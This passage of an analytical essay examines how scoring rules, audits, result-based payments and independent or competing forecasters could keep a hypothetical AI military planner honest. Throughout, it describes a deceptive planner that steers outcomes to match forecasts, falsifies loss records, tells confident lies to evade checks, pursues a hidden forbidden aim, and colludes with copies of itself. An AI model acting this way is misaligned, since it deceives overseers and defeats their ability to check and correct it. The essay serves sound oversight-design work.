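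If the reviewers know $L$, they can make the error for a yes-or-no event as small as they like by choosing a different proper scoring rule. But such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one and prove that every rule with a tight limit on the error has this kind of imbalance. If $L$ is a half and the reviewers want errors of no more than one percentage point, their rule's penalty for a slight misreport is about 65 times as large near 67% as near 50%. If $L$ is 1, it is about 4,000 times as large. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%.

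Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. No proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain level for every way the world might respond to the forecast. When the forecast's influence is small, that level grows at least in proportion to the influence. This limit applies to a trajectory forecast that covers eight or 64 possible sequences of results.

Oesterheld and colleagues got a rough idea of typical errors by generating 1,000 random ways in which a forecast might influence five outcomes. For 948 of them, they found the forecast that scores best under the quadratic rule. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones, was 0.100. That is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. These figures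 show that substantial errors are easy to produce, but they don't predict the size of a military planner's errors, because real reviewers don't react at random.

All these results assume that the AI is trying to get a good score. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, which explains the argument more plainly, states this assumption explicitly.

Developers could avoid this incentive by training the planner differently. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adjusting each new forecast to fit the outcomes that followed the previous one, while treating those outcomes as fixed. In the military example, a first forecast of 50% would produce failures 26% of the time. A second forecast of 26% would produce them 21.2% of the time, and a third of 21.2% would bring the rate to about 20.2%. The forecasts approach the honest 20%, and training never rewards the planner for changing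 the world. This method requires repeating the same operation many times, so in practice it would have to be done in simulated exercises.

### Paying a flat fee and auditing the planner

Chan proposes audits instead. He models a forecaster that receives a score and is penalised if an audit finds that it misreported. The chance of detection rises with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. In one of his models, the true probability drifts towards the forecast, as in the example above.

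Adding audits to a strictly proper score reduces the misreporting but doesn't end it. The planner that would forecast 10% without audits would forecast 15% if the expected audit penalty were 0.6 times the square of its misstatement, and 19% if it were 5.4 times the square. Larger penalties would bring the forecast closer to the honest 20%, but never all the way. Chan proves that under a strictly proper rule no penalty, however large, makes honesty exactly optimal unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

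He also considers the opposite influence, in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, voters who hear that their candidate is sure to win may stay home. Forecasters then shade their forecasts towards 50% instead of away from it. Reviewers who don't know how people will react therefore can't tell which way to correct a forecast.

His solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee instead of scoring the forecast. The report then affects the payoff only through the risk of failing an audit, which is smallest when the forecast is true.

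This works only if the auditors can learn the true probability. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one. A military staff might search the planner's simulations for a higher chance of failure than it reported, but only if the planner stored them and the staff could understand them. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. His model assumes that the forecaster already knows the true probability, but a flat fee gives a real planner no reason to work it out.

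### When the planner keeps the count

If the planner controls the record of losses, it doesn't need to waste any vehicles. It can forecast exactly 20 losses, lose 40 vehicles, record 20 and receive a perfect score. No scoring rule can prevent this, because every rule takes the recorded outcome as its input. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that someone can judge the outcome objectively. Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can't claim to have finished an unfinished task, although they allow him to hide a finished one.

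The count therefore has to come from a source the planner doesn't control. Repair depots and recovery crews could report directly to the reviewers, and inspectors could check serial numbers or compare the register with aerial photographs. The people who count shouldn't know the forecast, so that they can't adjust a doubtful case to fit it. Status messages from uncrewed vehicles may pass through the planner's own software, which could alter them, so having independent staff copy them into a separate register wouldn't make the count independent.

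Inspecting a sample of the vehicles can be enough to expose a false count. If the force has lost 40 of its 200 vehicles but the register shows only 20 losses, then 20 of the 180 vehicles listed as serviceable are wrecks. Inspectors who examined 20 of the 180 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one wreck. But they would have to choose the vehicles themselves and be able to reach them. If the planner could list the 20 wrecks as "out of contact", inspectors couldn't check them, so the counting rules should treat a vehicle as lost after a set period without independent contact.

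Inspectors can also look for waste among the vehicles listed as lost. If the planner abandoned five working vehicles to bring the total to 25, inspectors who examine five of the 25 at random have about a 71% chance of finding at least one undamaged vehicle. They would learn much less if the planner had sent the five on a pointless mission under enemy fire, because the vehicles would be real wrecks and the register would be correct.

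### Results that match too well

A forecast that exactly matches the results can be a sign of steering, because the unpredictability of war normally causes some error. The honest planner in the running example has about an 8% chance of losing exactly 20 vehicles. A planner that aims for 25 in the way described above loses exactly 25 vehicles 84% of the time, so an exact match is about ten times as likely from the steering planner.

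A single exact match is still far from proof of steering. If one planner in a hundred steers like this, the match raises the chance that this planner does so from 1% to about 10%. Luck is also more likely to produce a match if the staff round their counts. If they round to the nearest five, they would record an honest planner's losses as 20 about 38% of the time.

Some operations are predictable for good reasons. A plan that expends 20 one-way attack drones will lose exactly 20, and a commander may deliberately hold a force to a timetable so that neighbouring units can rely on it. The reviewers therefore need to ask how the planner achieved the match and what it cost. Losses that jump on the evening before a checkpoint would be suspicious, as would risky missions that stop on day 9 and resume on day 11. (Company managers who adjust their results to meet their own forecasts are a human counterpart,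 discussed later.)

A planner that makes a very narrow forecast, such as exactly 25 losses, is either claiming to know what the enemy, the weather and the machinery will do, or intending to cause that number of losses itself. Before the operation begins, reviewers should ask which of the planner's own orders would make the number so certain, and they can refuse any that serve no military purpose.

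A planner that knew the reviewers distrusted exact matches could avoid them. It could forecast 24 to 28 losses, pick a number in that range at random and steer towards it. Its expected penalty would be about 5.2, still less than a third of the honest planner's, and it would waste about one more vehicle than if it aimed for exactly 25.

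## Can one payment reward both good results and honest forecasts?

One payment can reward both good results and honest forecasts if the reviewers want only a single number from the planner, such as how many vehicles will survive. Getting an honest forecast of the whole campaign this way is much harder. The payment has to rise whenever the operation goes better, so that the planner never gains by abandoning vehicles to hit a forecast of exactly 25 losses. It also has to be highest, on average, when the planner reports what it believes.

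### A bonus for an ambitious promise

Soviet factories once earned bonuses for meeting targets, so managers tried to convince their superiors that their factories could produce very little. An approval-seeking planner that forecasts 30 losses while expecting 20 does the same thing. In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a scheme meant to encourage more ambitious targets, and Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out what a manager would promise under it. Paying only for output would have removed the temptation to understate, but Weitzman points out that an economy needs targets so that factories know in advance what other factories will deliver. Military units that depend on one another have the same need.

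Under the scheme, the superiors set a tentative target with a bonus attached, and the manager may then choose a higher or lower one. The planned bonus rises by $b$ for each unit promised. At the end, the factory gains $a$ for each unit above its promise and loses $c$ for each unit below it, with $a<b<c$. If the planner promises that $t$ vehicles will survive and $y$ do, its payment (apart from a fixed sum) is

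$$b\,t + a\,(y-t)\ \text{ if } y \ge t, \qquad b\,t - c\,(t-y)\ \text{ if } y < t .$$

Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 5 points, and the planner expects 180 of its 200 vehicles to survive, with a standard deviation of 5.

| Promise | Payment if exactly 180 survive | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 350.0 | 349.8 |
| 176.6 | 356.6 | 353.6 |
| 180 | 360.0 | 352.0 |
| 185 | 345.0 | 343.3 |

A planner that knew the result for certain would promise exactly that number. An uncertain planner should promise a little less. Raising the promise by one vehicle gains two points, but it gives up one point if the result is above the promise and costs five if the result is below. So the planner ends up one point better off or three points worse off, and it should keep raising its promise until the chance of meeting it falls to three-quarters. In general, Weitzman shows that the best promise satisfies

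$$P(y \ge t) = \frac{c-b}{c-a} .$$

With these rates, the planner promises the lower quartile of its belief distribution, about 176.6 vehicles. The reviewers know the rates, so they know which quantile the promise represents.

The planner gains nothing by wasting vehicles, because each additional loss lowers its score by one point if it is above its promise and by five if it is below. If it promised 175 and then abandoned vehicles until 25 were lost, it would on average waste 5.4 vehicles and lose 5.4 points.

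Rearranging the formula shows why this works. The payment equals two points for every surviving vehicle, minus a penalty of one point for each vehicle above the promise or three for each vehicle below it. That penalty is a proper score for the lower quartile. Wasting a vehicle can reduce the penalty by at most one point, but it always loses the two points for a surviving vehicle. Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, noticed that the penalty has the same form as a shopkeeper's problem of how much stock to hold, where promising too much corresponds to having unsold goods and promising too little to running out.

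Weitzman recommends setting each rate to match what a unit of output is worth. Here $b$ would be the value of one more vehicle that neighbouring units had been told to expect, $a$ the value of one that turned up unexpectedly, and $c$ the harm of being one short. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set their rates. Their rules only required $a$ to be at least 30% below $b$, and $c$ at least 30% above it. If both gaps were exactly 30%, a manager would promise the median.

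The planner may also be able to improve the result with extra effort, such as sending crews to recover damaged vehicles. If each recovery lowers its score by three points, it will recover vehicles whenever the count is below its promise, because each missing vehicle would lower it by five. Weitzman's formula still holds, with three in place of $c$, so the planner now promises its median of 180. The final count is then exactly 180 about half the time. This is also outcome steering, but it gives the commanders more working vehicles.

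It is a good trade for them only if three points is the full value of what is lost in a recovery. Hildebrandt extends the model to a producer that pays part of its own costs, and finds that it keeps spending until the extra bonus equals its share of the extra cost. An AI planner loses no points for using fuel or losing the lives of recovery crews unless the reviewers deduct them. Without that deduction, it would sacrifice almost anything to save one more vehicle.

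### Where the promise falls short

The reviewers learn only one number from the planner's promise, and different forecasts can produce the same number. A planner that expected 182 survivors with a standard deviation of 8 would also promise 176.6, but it would consider a loss of 40 or more vehicles about a hundred times as likely. A planner that disliked uncertain payments would promise less than its lower quartile, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was being cautious or had a more pessimistic forecast.

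The scheme also favours predictable plans. The planner's expected payment is two points per expected survivor minus about 1.27 points per vehicle of standard deviation. It therefore expects more points for a plan that saves 178 vehicles with a standard deviation of 1 (354.7 points) than for one that saves 180 with a standard deviation of 5 (353.6). If other units depend on the promised number, and the rates reflect this, the more predictable plan is better. Otherwise the commanders lose two more vehicles on average just to make the forecast more accurate.

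The problem is harder when the planner expects further operations. Weitzman (1980) writes in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that economic planners almost universally base future targets partly on current performance. In the Soviet scheme, raising the tentative target by one unit without raising its bonus lowers the whole payment by $b$. Suppose that for each additional survivor the reviewers raise the tentative target of every later operation by half a vehicle. The planner then gains one point now for each vehicle saved above the promise, but loses one point in each later operation. If two or more operations are still to come, the planner earns more points in total by wasting that vehicle.

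The Soviet rules reduced this problem by fixing each year's numbers at the start of a five-year plan, though vague provisions allowed changes in extraordinary situations. Reviewers could likewise fix the tentative targets for all three checkpoints before the operation begins. The problem would return if they used the results of this operation to set targets for the next. *Combining Company's Objectives and Forecast under the Soviet Incentive System* (Cheng, 2022) adapts the scheme to debt collectors' pay and treats setting the company's target as the key to making it work.

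### Forecasting success or failure

For a yes-or-no objective, the same approach can give the reviewers an exact probability. Let $y$ be 1 if the operation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $r$ be the planner's reported chance of success. Add one point for success to the Brier score:

$$-(r-y)^2 + y = 2ry - r^2 .$$

A planner that believes the chance of success is $q$ still does best by reporting $q$, and then expects to earn $q^2$ points. This amount rises with $q$, so the planner has an incentive to make the operation succeed. In the earlier bridge example, it expects 0.49 points from a 70% chance of success, 0.64 from an 80% chance, and nothing from certain failure. If the success bonus were much smaller than one point, certain failure would sometimes earn more than an uncertain success.

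Shi and colleagues call a prediction mechanism "principal-aligned" if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that the person paying them would not want. They characterise all proper scoring rules with this property. They also find that, with $n$ forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism costs on the order of $n$ times as much in the worst case as a mechanism without the property.

Some prediction markets, for example, pay each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast. If one forecaster gives the operation an 80% chance of success and another lowers this to 50%, then under the Brier score the second earns 0.39 points if the operation fails and loses 0.21 if it succeeds. The second forecaster would profit from sabotage unless the reviewers also paid it at least 0.60 points for success. They would have to offer a similar payment to everyone who might lower the forecast.

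### Why results reveal only an average

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The person seeking advice follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the forecast and the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the payment rule proper if the expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value to that person and forecasting its outcome honestly.

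They show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the staff will rate the operation's result from 0 to 10, and each share pays that rating in points. The price of shares rises steadily, so a planner holding $m$ shares has paid $m^2/2$ points in total. A planner that expects a rating of 6 should buy 6 shares, for an expected profit of $36-18=18$ points. Buying 4 or 8 shares would bring an expected profit of 16. The number it buys therefore reveals the rating it expects. Because its shares pay more when the result is rated higher, it also wants to propose the best plan it can find.

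No proper rule can reward the planner for revealing anything more about its plan's outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove this in general, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose two plans have the same expected rating, but an honest forecast of plan A would earn more than an honest forecast of plan B. A slightly worse version of A would still earn more than B, so the planner would recommend it over the better plan. A proper rule must therefore pay the same, on average, for honest forecasts with the same expected rating.
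2. If the planner's report stays fixed, its expected payment is a straight-line function of the true probabilities. Among outcomes with the same expected rating, that line can never rise above what an honest forecast would earn, but it reaches that level when the report is true.
3. A straight line that touches its ceiling in the middle of its range must be flat. So any report with the right expected rating earns as much as the truth, as long as it gives some probability to everything that could really happen.

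A yes-or-no objective avoids the problem because its average is the chance of success, which is the whole forecast. Vehicle losses are different. If the commanders cared only about how many vehicles survived, a planner expecting 180 with a standard deviation of 5 would lose nothing by reporting a standard deviation of 20. A payment purely for results removes the reason to sabotage the operation, but it doesn't penalize overly broad forecasts.

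The theorem does allow the reviewers to reward full forecasts of facts that the plan can't change. They could withhold an intelligence report on the enemy's reserves, ask the planner to assign probabilities to what the report might contain, and grade those probabilities with a Brier score. This would test the planner's knowledge of the enemy, but a planner could be honest about enemy reserves and still lie about its own losses.

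### Adding a small score for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues find a way to get the rest of the forecast, provided that the commanders' options differ enough in value. In their model, an agent acts on whichever option the forecast makes look best, and the forecast affects the outcome only through that choice. They pay the forecaster the value of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small proper score for the forecast of the chosen option:

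$$\text{value of the result} + \Delta \times \text{forecast score},$$

where the forecast score also runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier $\Delta$ must be smaller than the smallest difference in expected value between any two options. The forecaster can then never gain enough accuracy to make up for steering the agent to a worse option, and once the best option is chosen, only a true forecast of it earns the most.

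Suppose plan A has an expected value of 0.70 but is hard to predict, so an honest forecast scores 0.3. Plan B has an expected value of 0.60 and a perfectly predictable outcome, so an honest forecast scores 1. If the score's weight, $\Delta$, is 0.05, the planner expects 0.715 from A and 0.65 from B, so it does better if the reviewers choose A. If $\Delta$ is 0.20, it expects 0.76 from A and 0.80 from B, so it steers them towards B, the worse plan. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) plots the payment with and without the small score. Paying for value alone produces a plateau of equally good reports, and adding the score produces a single peak.

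The size condition is reasonable for a choice between a few very different options. Boeken and colleagues give the examples of a risky operation and a bold marketing campaign. The condition is much harder to meet in a military campaign, because the planner can change its plan in tiny steps. If value were the share of the 200 vehicles that survived, wasting one would lower it by 0.005. The multiplier would have to be smaller than that, so even the worst possible forecast would reduce the planner's payment by less than wasting one vehicle would.

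Breaking the condition may still be tolerable, because the score can never add more than $\Delta$. A planner that cares only about the payment will therefore never choose a plan whose expected value is more than $\Delta$ below the best. If reviewers set $\Delta$ at 0.05, they risk losing at most 5% of the scale. But lying about the chosen plan can't reduce the planner's payment by more than 0.05, which is a weak deterrent when the approval prize is large. Doubling the whole payment would double the penalty for lying relative to that prize without making the planner sacrifice any more of the operation's value.

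For vehicle counts, the reviewers can rule out waste without making the score tiny. They could award two points per surviving vehicle and subtract a penalty for the forecast, the continuous ranked probability score of the full distribution. Losing one more vehicle forfeits two points and lowers the penalty by at most one, so the planner never gains by wasting vehicles, and it still does best by reporting its whole distribution honestly. But it would prefer a plan certain to save 179 vehicles (358 points) to the sound plan, which saves 180 on average (357.2 points).

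To remove the preference for predictable plans as well, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities, so that an honest 50% does as well as an honest 100%. The reviewers don't know the true probabilities, but they can estimate the gap from repeated trials. If $n$ independent trials of the same option succeed with frequency $\hat p$ after a forecast of $f$, the estimate is

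$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1} .$$

The subtracted term corrects for luck. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% and there are two trials. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 if both trials give the same result and −0.25 if they differ, which averages zero. A forecast of 80% gets an average penalty of 0.09, the square of its error. In this model, combining the penalty with a payment for results would reward both the best plan and an honest forecast of it, whatever the gap between options. The method needs at least two trials, and a campaign happens only once, but reviewers might use it for repeated tasks such as supply convoys, or in simulated exercises.

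### The planner with a hidden aim

Payments for results work better than pure forecast scores against the deceptive planner in the running example. Under a pure score, that planner could forecast its 40 losses honestly and do as well as the honest planner. Under Weitzman's scheme, it would promise about 156.6 survivors and expect 313.6 points, 40 fewer than the honest planner with the sound plan. The 20 extra losses reduce its score whether or not it admits to them.

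If the reviewers rejected any plan that promised fewer than 170 survivors, the planner would have to lie to get approval. Promising 170 would cut its expected payment to about 289.8 points. The planner would then gain from lying and diverting the vehicles only if its hidden aim were worth more than about 64 points to it.

A planner that will reach its goal by day 9 may value that goal far more than the payment, or may place no value on points. In either case, the payment deters it no better than a scoring rule would.

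Even a planner that wants only approval can keep some reason to exaggerate. Suppose it receives a fixed share of the plan's value to the earlier reviewers, who valued success at 60 and failure at −40 and so broke even at a 40% chance of success. If approval is worth as much to the planner as its share of 5 points of the commanders' value, it will still push for any plan with more than a 35% chance of success. Doubling its share would raise that threshold to 37.5%, but no finite share would raise it to 40%.

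The planner might also pursue a hidden aim without causing any damage that the payment measures. For example, it could use the vehicles for the forbidden objective, return them all by day 10, and receive the same payment as if it had obeyed.

### Putting a campaign into one figure

The number of surviving vehicles is an absurd military objective, though it keeps the arithmetic simple. A planner could keep all 200 vehicles in their sheds, promise that 200 would survive, and collect 400 points, more than it could expect from any real operation.

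The commanders therefore have to say how many vehicles the objective is worth. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of taking a bridge and will lose 20 vehicles. If the bridge is worth 30 vehicles, the attack gains the equivalent of one vehicle on average ($0.7\times30-20$), but if the bridge is worth 25, the attack loses the equivalent of 2.5. A planner rewarded for results would recommend the attack only if the bridge were valued at 30, and few commanders could say with confidence which figure was right.

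Governments have tried this kind of valuation for equipment. Hildebrandt describes American defence and space contracts that combined cost, schedule and performance into one profit figure. In a guide, the Department of Defense and NASA told officials to first determine the value of each characteristic they meant to reward. Hildebrandt suggested also paying contractors for accurate performance targets, because the government trains maintenance crews and makes other preparations before the equipment arrives. Officials can estimate what a more reliable engine will save in repairs, but they have no comparable way to price civilian deaths, an ally's trust or the risk of a wider war.

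The payment gives the planner no incentive to consider anything the commanders leave out of the figure. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a proper rule must pay the same for any two outcomes with the same stated figure. If the figure leaves out damage to a town, the planner earns the same whether the operation destroys the town or spares it. Hildebrandt mentions a simpler case from Orange, California, where police officers were to get a 1% raise for every 3% fall in rape, robbery, burglary and car theft. The formula gave them nothing for reducing other crimes.

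Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to a principal whose values are uncertain and find a similar overpayment. Instead of using a formula, the reviewers could also grade the result themselves after the operation and count harms that nobody had listed in advance. But they would then reward whatever impressed them, and much of what they knew about the operation would come from the planner.

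## Would an independent forecaster remove the incentive to lie?

An independent forecaster stops the planner from excusing losses in advance by predicting them itself, but it can't reveal a hidden aim unless the plan contains some sign of it. The deceptive planner in the running example intends to lose 40 vehicles on a mission that should involve 20 losses. A second AI system that reads only the submitted plan will probably forecast about 20. On day 10, the reviewers can compare the 40 losses with a forecast that the planner didn't write. Before then, they get a warning only if the second system notices that the plan may have another purpose.

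### One AI plans and another forecasts

The simplest design uses one system to plan and another to forecast. The planner recommends a plan and gets a higher reward the better the operation turns out, so it gains nothing by wasting vehicles. The forecaster reads the plan and states probabilities for the results, which it can't influence, and the reviewers grade it with a proper scoring rule. The two systems can have different information and beliefs. The forecaster also supplies the whole distribution of results, which rewarding the planner for results can't elicit.

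The planner has to choose its plan before the forecaster gives its forecast. Otherwise the forecaster could mislead the planner into choosing whichever option was easiest to predict. Using the forecast to approve or refuse the plan creates a similar risk, because a forecaster that isn't penalized when a plan is refused can gain by making a hard-to-predict plan look bad. The reviewers could avoid this by opening the forecast only after they approve the plan, but any warning in it would then come too late to affect their decision.

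With this design, the deceptive planner can no longer protect itself with a broad forecast, because 40 losses would still look very unlikely under the independent forecaster's narrow one.

The plan may also contain clues, such as fuel deliveries to a road that leads away from the objective. If these make the forecaster think there is a 10% chance of a hidden diversion, it gets the best expected score by including that chance in its forecast. The probability it gives to the loss of 36 or more vehicles then rises from 0.1% to about 8%, and the reviewers can ask why. If the planner openly forecasts 40 losses and claims that the mission requires them, the forecaster's estimate of 20 contradicts that explanation.

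### A broad forecast next to a narrow one

The reviewers can learn more by asking both the planner and the independent forecaster for a forecast, and sealing each forecast before the other system sees it. The deceptive planner could report the stretched 80% range of 13.6 to 46.4 vehicles, but so could an honest planner facing unfamiliar air defences. If the air defences are the reason, an independent forecaster with access to the same intelligence should also report a wide range. If it reports 13.6 to 26.4, nothing in the plan explains the planner's extra uncertainty, and the reviewers should investigate.

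Overseers can ask the planner for its reasons, check the facts behind them, and give those facts to the independent forecaster for a new forecast. A good reason should widen the forecaster's range.

A planner that expects this comparison can guess the outsider's forecast and report it as its own. The two forecasts then agree, so the reviewers get no warning. This is the confident lie again, and a planner that will reach its goal by day 9 can accept the score penalty for it.

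### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reviewers who want to choose a plan using forecasts need forecasters with no stake in the choice. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, achieves this by making two or more forecasters compete. Each gives probabilities for the results of every option. The reviewers carry out one option, and forecaster $i$ receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

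$$S_i = s(p_i,x) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} s(p_j,x) .$$

Here $s$ is a proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, $p_i$ is the forecast for the chosen option, $x$ is the result and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The payments always add to zero. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* had already proposed basing each forecaster's payment on how their score compares with the others' average. Hudson shows the effect of this when the forecasts also determine a decision.

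The reviewers also follow an optimistic rule. If the forecasters disagree about an option, the reviewers use the more favourable forecast. They then choose the option that looks best.

The earlier choice was between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 10% chance. A lone forecaster graded with the Brier score gains by understating A's chance. Now suppose two forecasters both know the true chances.

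1. If both are honest, the reviewers choose A and each forecaster expects a payment of zero. It would also be zero if they chose B, so neither forecaster gains from B being more predictable.
2. If one claims that A has a 5% chance, the reviewers act on the other's 50% and still choose A. The liar expects to lose about 0.20, which the honest forecaster gains.
3. If both claim 5%, the reviewers choose B and both expect zero. Either could gain 0.20 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie is unstable.
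4. If both claim that B has a 60% chance, the reviewers choose B. Either could report the true 10% without changing the choice, and gain 0.25.

Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the reviewers choose the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every forecast for that option is honest. The forecasts can cover the whole distribution of results. The reviewers only have to know which forecast they prefer, whereas to pay a planner for results they would have to put a value on each result. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, and concludes that honest forecasts of this kind are unlikely to arise by accident.

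The reviewers have to base payment on the difference in scores rather than give the winner a prize. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

A vague option such as "take the bridge" covers many plans, so a forecaster could still influence which version the reviewers choose. Hudson's solution is to split the full list of detailed plans in half, ask for forecasts of what will happen if the reviewers choose from each half, and repeat with the half with the better forecast. About 20 rounds would be enough for a million plans.

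Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. During training, the forecasting models could raise their scores by influencing a simulated decision-maker. Models trained only on their own scores became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving.

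Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Making two slightly different forecasts from the same model compete removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training that took away the model's influence. These results support the theory in a toy setting, but none of the models had a hidden aim or secret knowledge of the operation.

### Forecasters who know different things

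Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every option. Suppose instead that two forecasters know plan A has a 60% chance of success, but only one knows that plan B has a 20% chance. The other believes B has a 65% chance. Under the optimistic rule, the reviewers choose B because of one forecaster's honest mistake.

Hudson shows that two forecasters with the same information also stay honest if the reviewers average their forecasts. In this example, however, one forecaster is better informed and can gain by lying when forecasts are averaged. It can report 0% for A and the true 20% for B. The averages are then 30% and 42.5%, so the reviewers choose B and never test the false figure for A. The liar gains 0.20 because its forecast for B is much more accurate than its rival's.

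The same problem makes it dangerous to let the planner compete, because the contest could reward it for pursuing its hidden aim. Suppose it truthfully forecasts 40 losses while an outsider forecasts 20. Under the optimistic rule, the reviewers act on the forecast of 20 and approve the plan. The planner then loses 40 vehicles as intended and, under the continuous ranked probability score, expects to beat the outsider by 14.4 vehicles' worth of score.

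If only outsiders compete, each has a good reason to look for clues, since finding one that a rival missed increases its reward. But the optimistic rule would still make the reviewers ignore the forecaster that noticed the misdirected fuel. Investigating the disagreement is a better way to detect a hidden aim.

### Could the forecasters collude?

Forecasters scored separately can raise their combined score by coordinating their reports. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, their honest reports total 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report 60%, the totals are 2.52 and 1.92, a gain of 0.14 either way. The collusion also hides their disagreement, which reviewers looking for a hidden aim most need to see.

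With two forecasters, zero-sum scoring removes this gain, because the total is always zero. With three or more, a group can still gain at the others' expense. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves this for any group whose members disagree and that leaves out at least one forecaster. Neyman and Roughgarden give a formula that prevents any group from having a guaranteed gain. But with three or more forecasters, the average payment for honesty under that formula depends on how predictable the event is, so the forecasters again have a stake in which plan the reviewers choose. Joint scoring is therefore safest with two forecasters.

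None of these formulas helps much if the forecasters care about something more than their scores. If both are copies of the deceptive planner, they may share its aim. Both can then forecast 20 losses and score zero, even though reporting 40 would raise either one's expected score by 14.4 vehicles. They may not need to communicate, because each can predict the other's report from what it would report itself. A forecaster from another developer is less likely to share the planner's aim, but it may still make the same mistakes.

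### Letting agreement approve a plan

Hill and Blair propose two automatic checks, or "gates", using independently developed AI systems. The recommendation goes to the commander if the systems' outputs agree, and people investigate if they don't. Hill and Blair adapted both gates from artillery, where gunners fire only when separately calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance, and correct their aim by measuring how far early shots miss.

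Firing solutions are easier to compare than campaign plans, because a given target and gun leave little room for different answers. Several good plans may exist for the same campaign, so two sound planners could easily disagree. It makes more sense to give every system the same plan and compare their forecasts. A firing solution can also be checked sooner than a campaign forecast, because gunners soon see where the shell lands. Pfaff argues that the usual grounds for trusting a military AI, such as validation and past performance, help least when its output is about the future.

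In the running example, the disagreement gate would catch the stretched forecast, which gives heavy losses a far higher probability than the outsiders' forecasts do. The agreement gate would pass the confident lie because the planner's forecast would match the others, so agreement shouldn't replace the checkpoints.

The other systems should give probabilities, not just recommend approving or refusing the plan, and they should do so before they see the planner's forecast. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and a rival adviser when observers see results only for the option taken. A scoring test can eventually identify the better-informed party if the two choose simultaneously, but in general no such test works if one reacts to the other. The tests can also distort decisions. With two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed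 party and guarantee more than half of the best achievable result.

### Do separately built systems make separate mistakes?

Systems from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions with known answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by about 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% if the correlation is 0.2.

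The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the shared misjudgement. Spiro measures each error against what happened, so when an unlikely event occurs, even two perfect forecasters show the same large error. The models are also old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

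A legal benchmark is more encouraging for the disagreement gate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so at least one disagreed with the majority on about nine-tenths of the questions the majority got wrong. People who investigated every disagreement could have caught those errors, though with 15 models they would probably have had to investigate many correct majority answers too.

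Answering multiple-choice law questions is very different from searching a plan for a hidden purpose. Reviewers could test the second skill directly by writing exercise plans, adding secret diversions to some of them, and counting how often the outsiders' forecasts change. If every system misses the same diversions, adding more systems won't help.

### What the planner knows and the outsider doesn't

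An honest planner may forecast better than any outsider because it knows how it will respond to events. It might know that it will withdraw if the enemy moves a brigade on day 6, while the outsider has to guess. The reviewers can reduce this advantage by requiring the plan to include such conditional orders and by giving the outsider all the intelligence the planner used.

A copy of the planner would predict those responses better than a system from another developer, but it would also be more likely to share any hidden aim the planner has. Reviewers could use one of each and investigate when the copy's forecast is much broader than the other system's.

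The deceptive planner can still leave its real orders out of the plan, so the outsider forecasts an operation that will never happen. The reviewers can respond by showing the outsider each order as the planner issues it. If 20 vehicles leave the planned route on day 6, the outsider can raise its forecast that day, four days before the checkpoint. This works only if the orders reach the outsider without passing through software the planner controls.

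### A plan that honest outsiders misjudge

Independent forecasters may underrate an excellent plan because it is unlike anything they have seen. Forecasters trained on earlier campaigns would probably have rated Grant's march on Vicksburg poorly. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that consensus among a government's AI systems would make surprise more likely. It cites Handel's paradox, that a very risky move can become less risky because nobody expects it. If independent forecasters rate a plan as hopeless, the enemy's AI may do the same, and the plan may then work because the enemy doesn't expect it.

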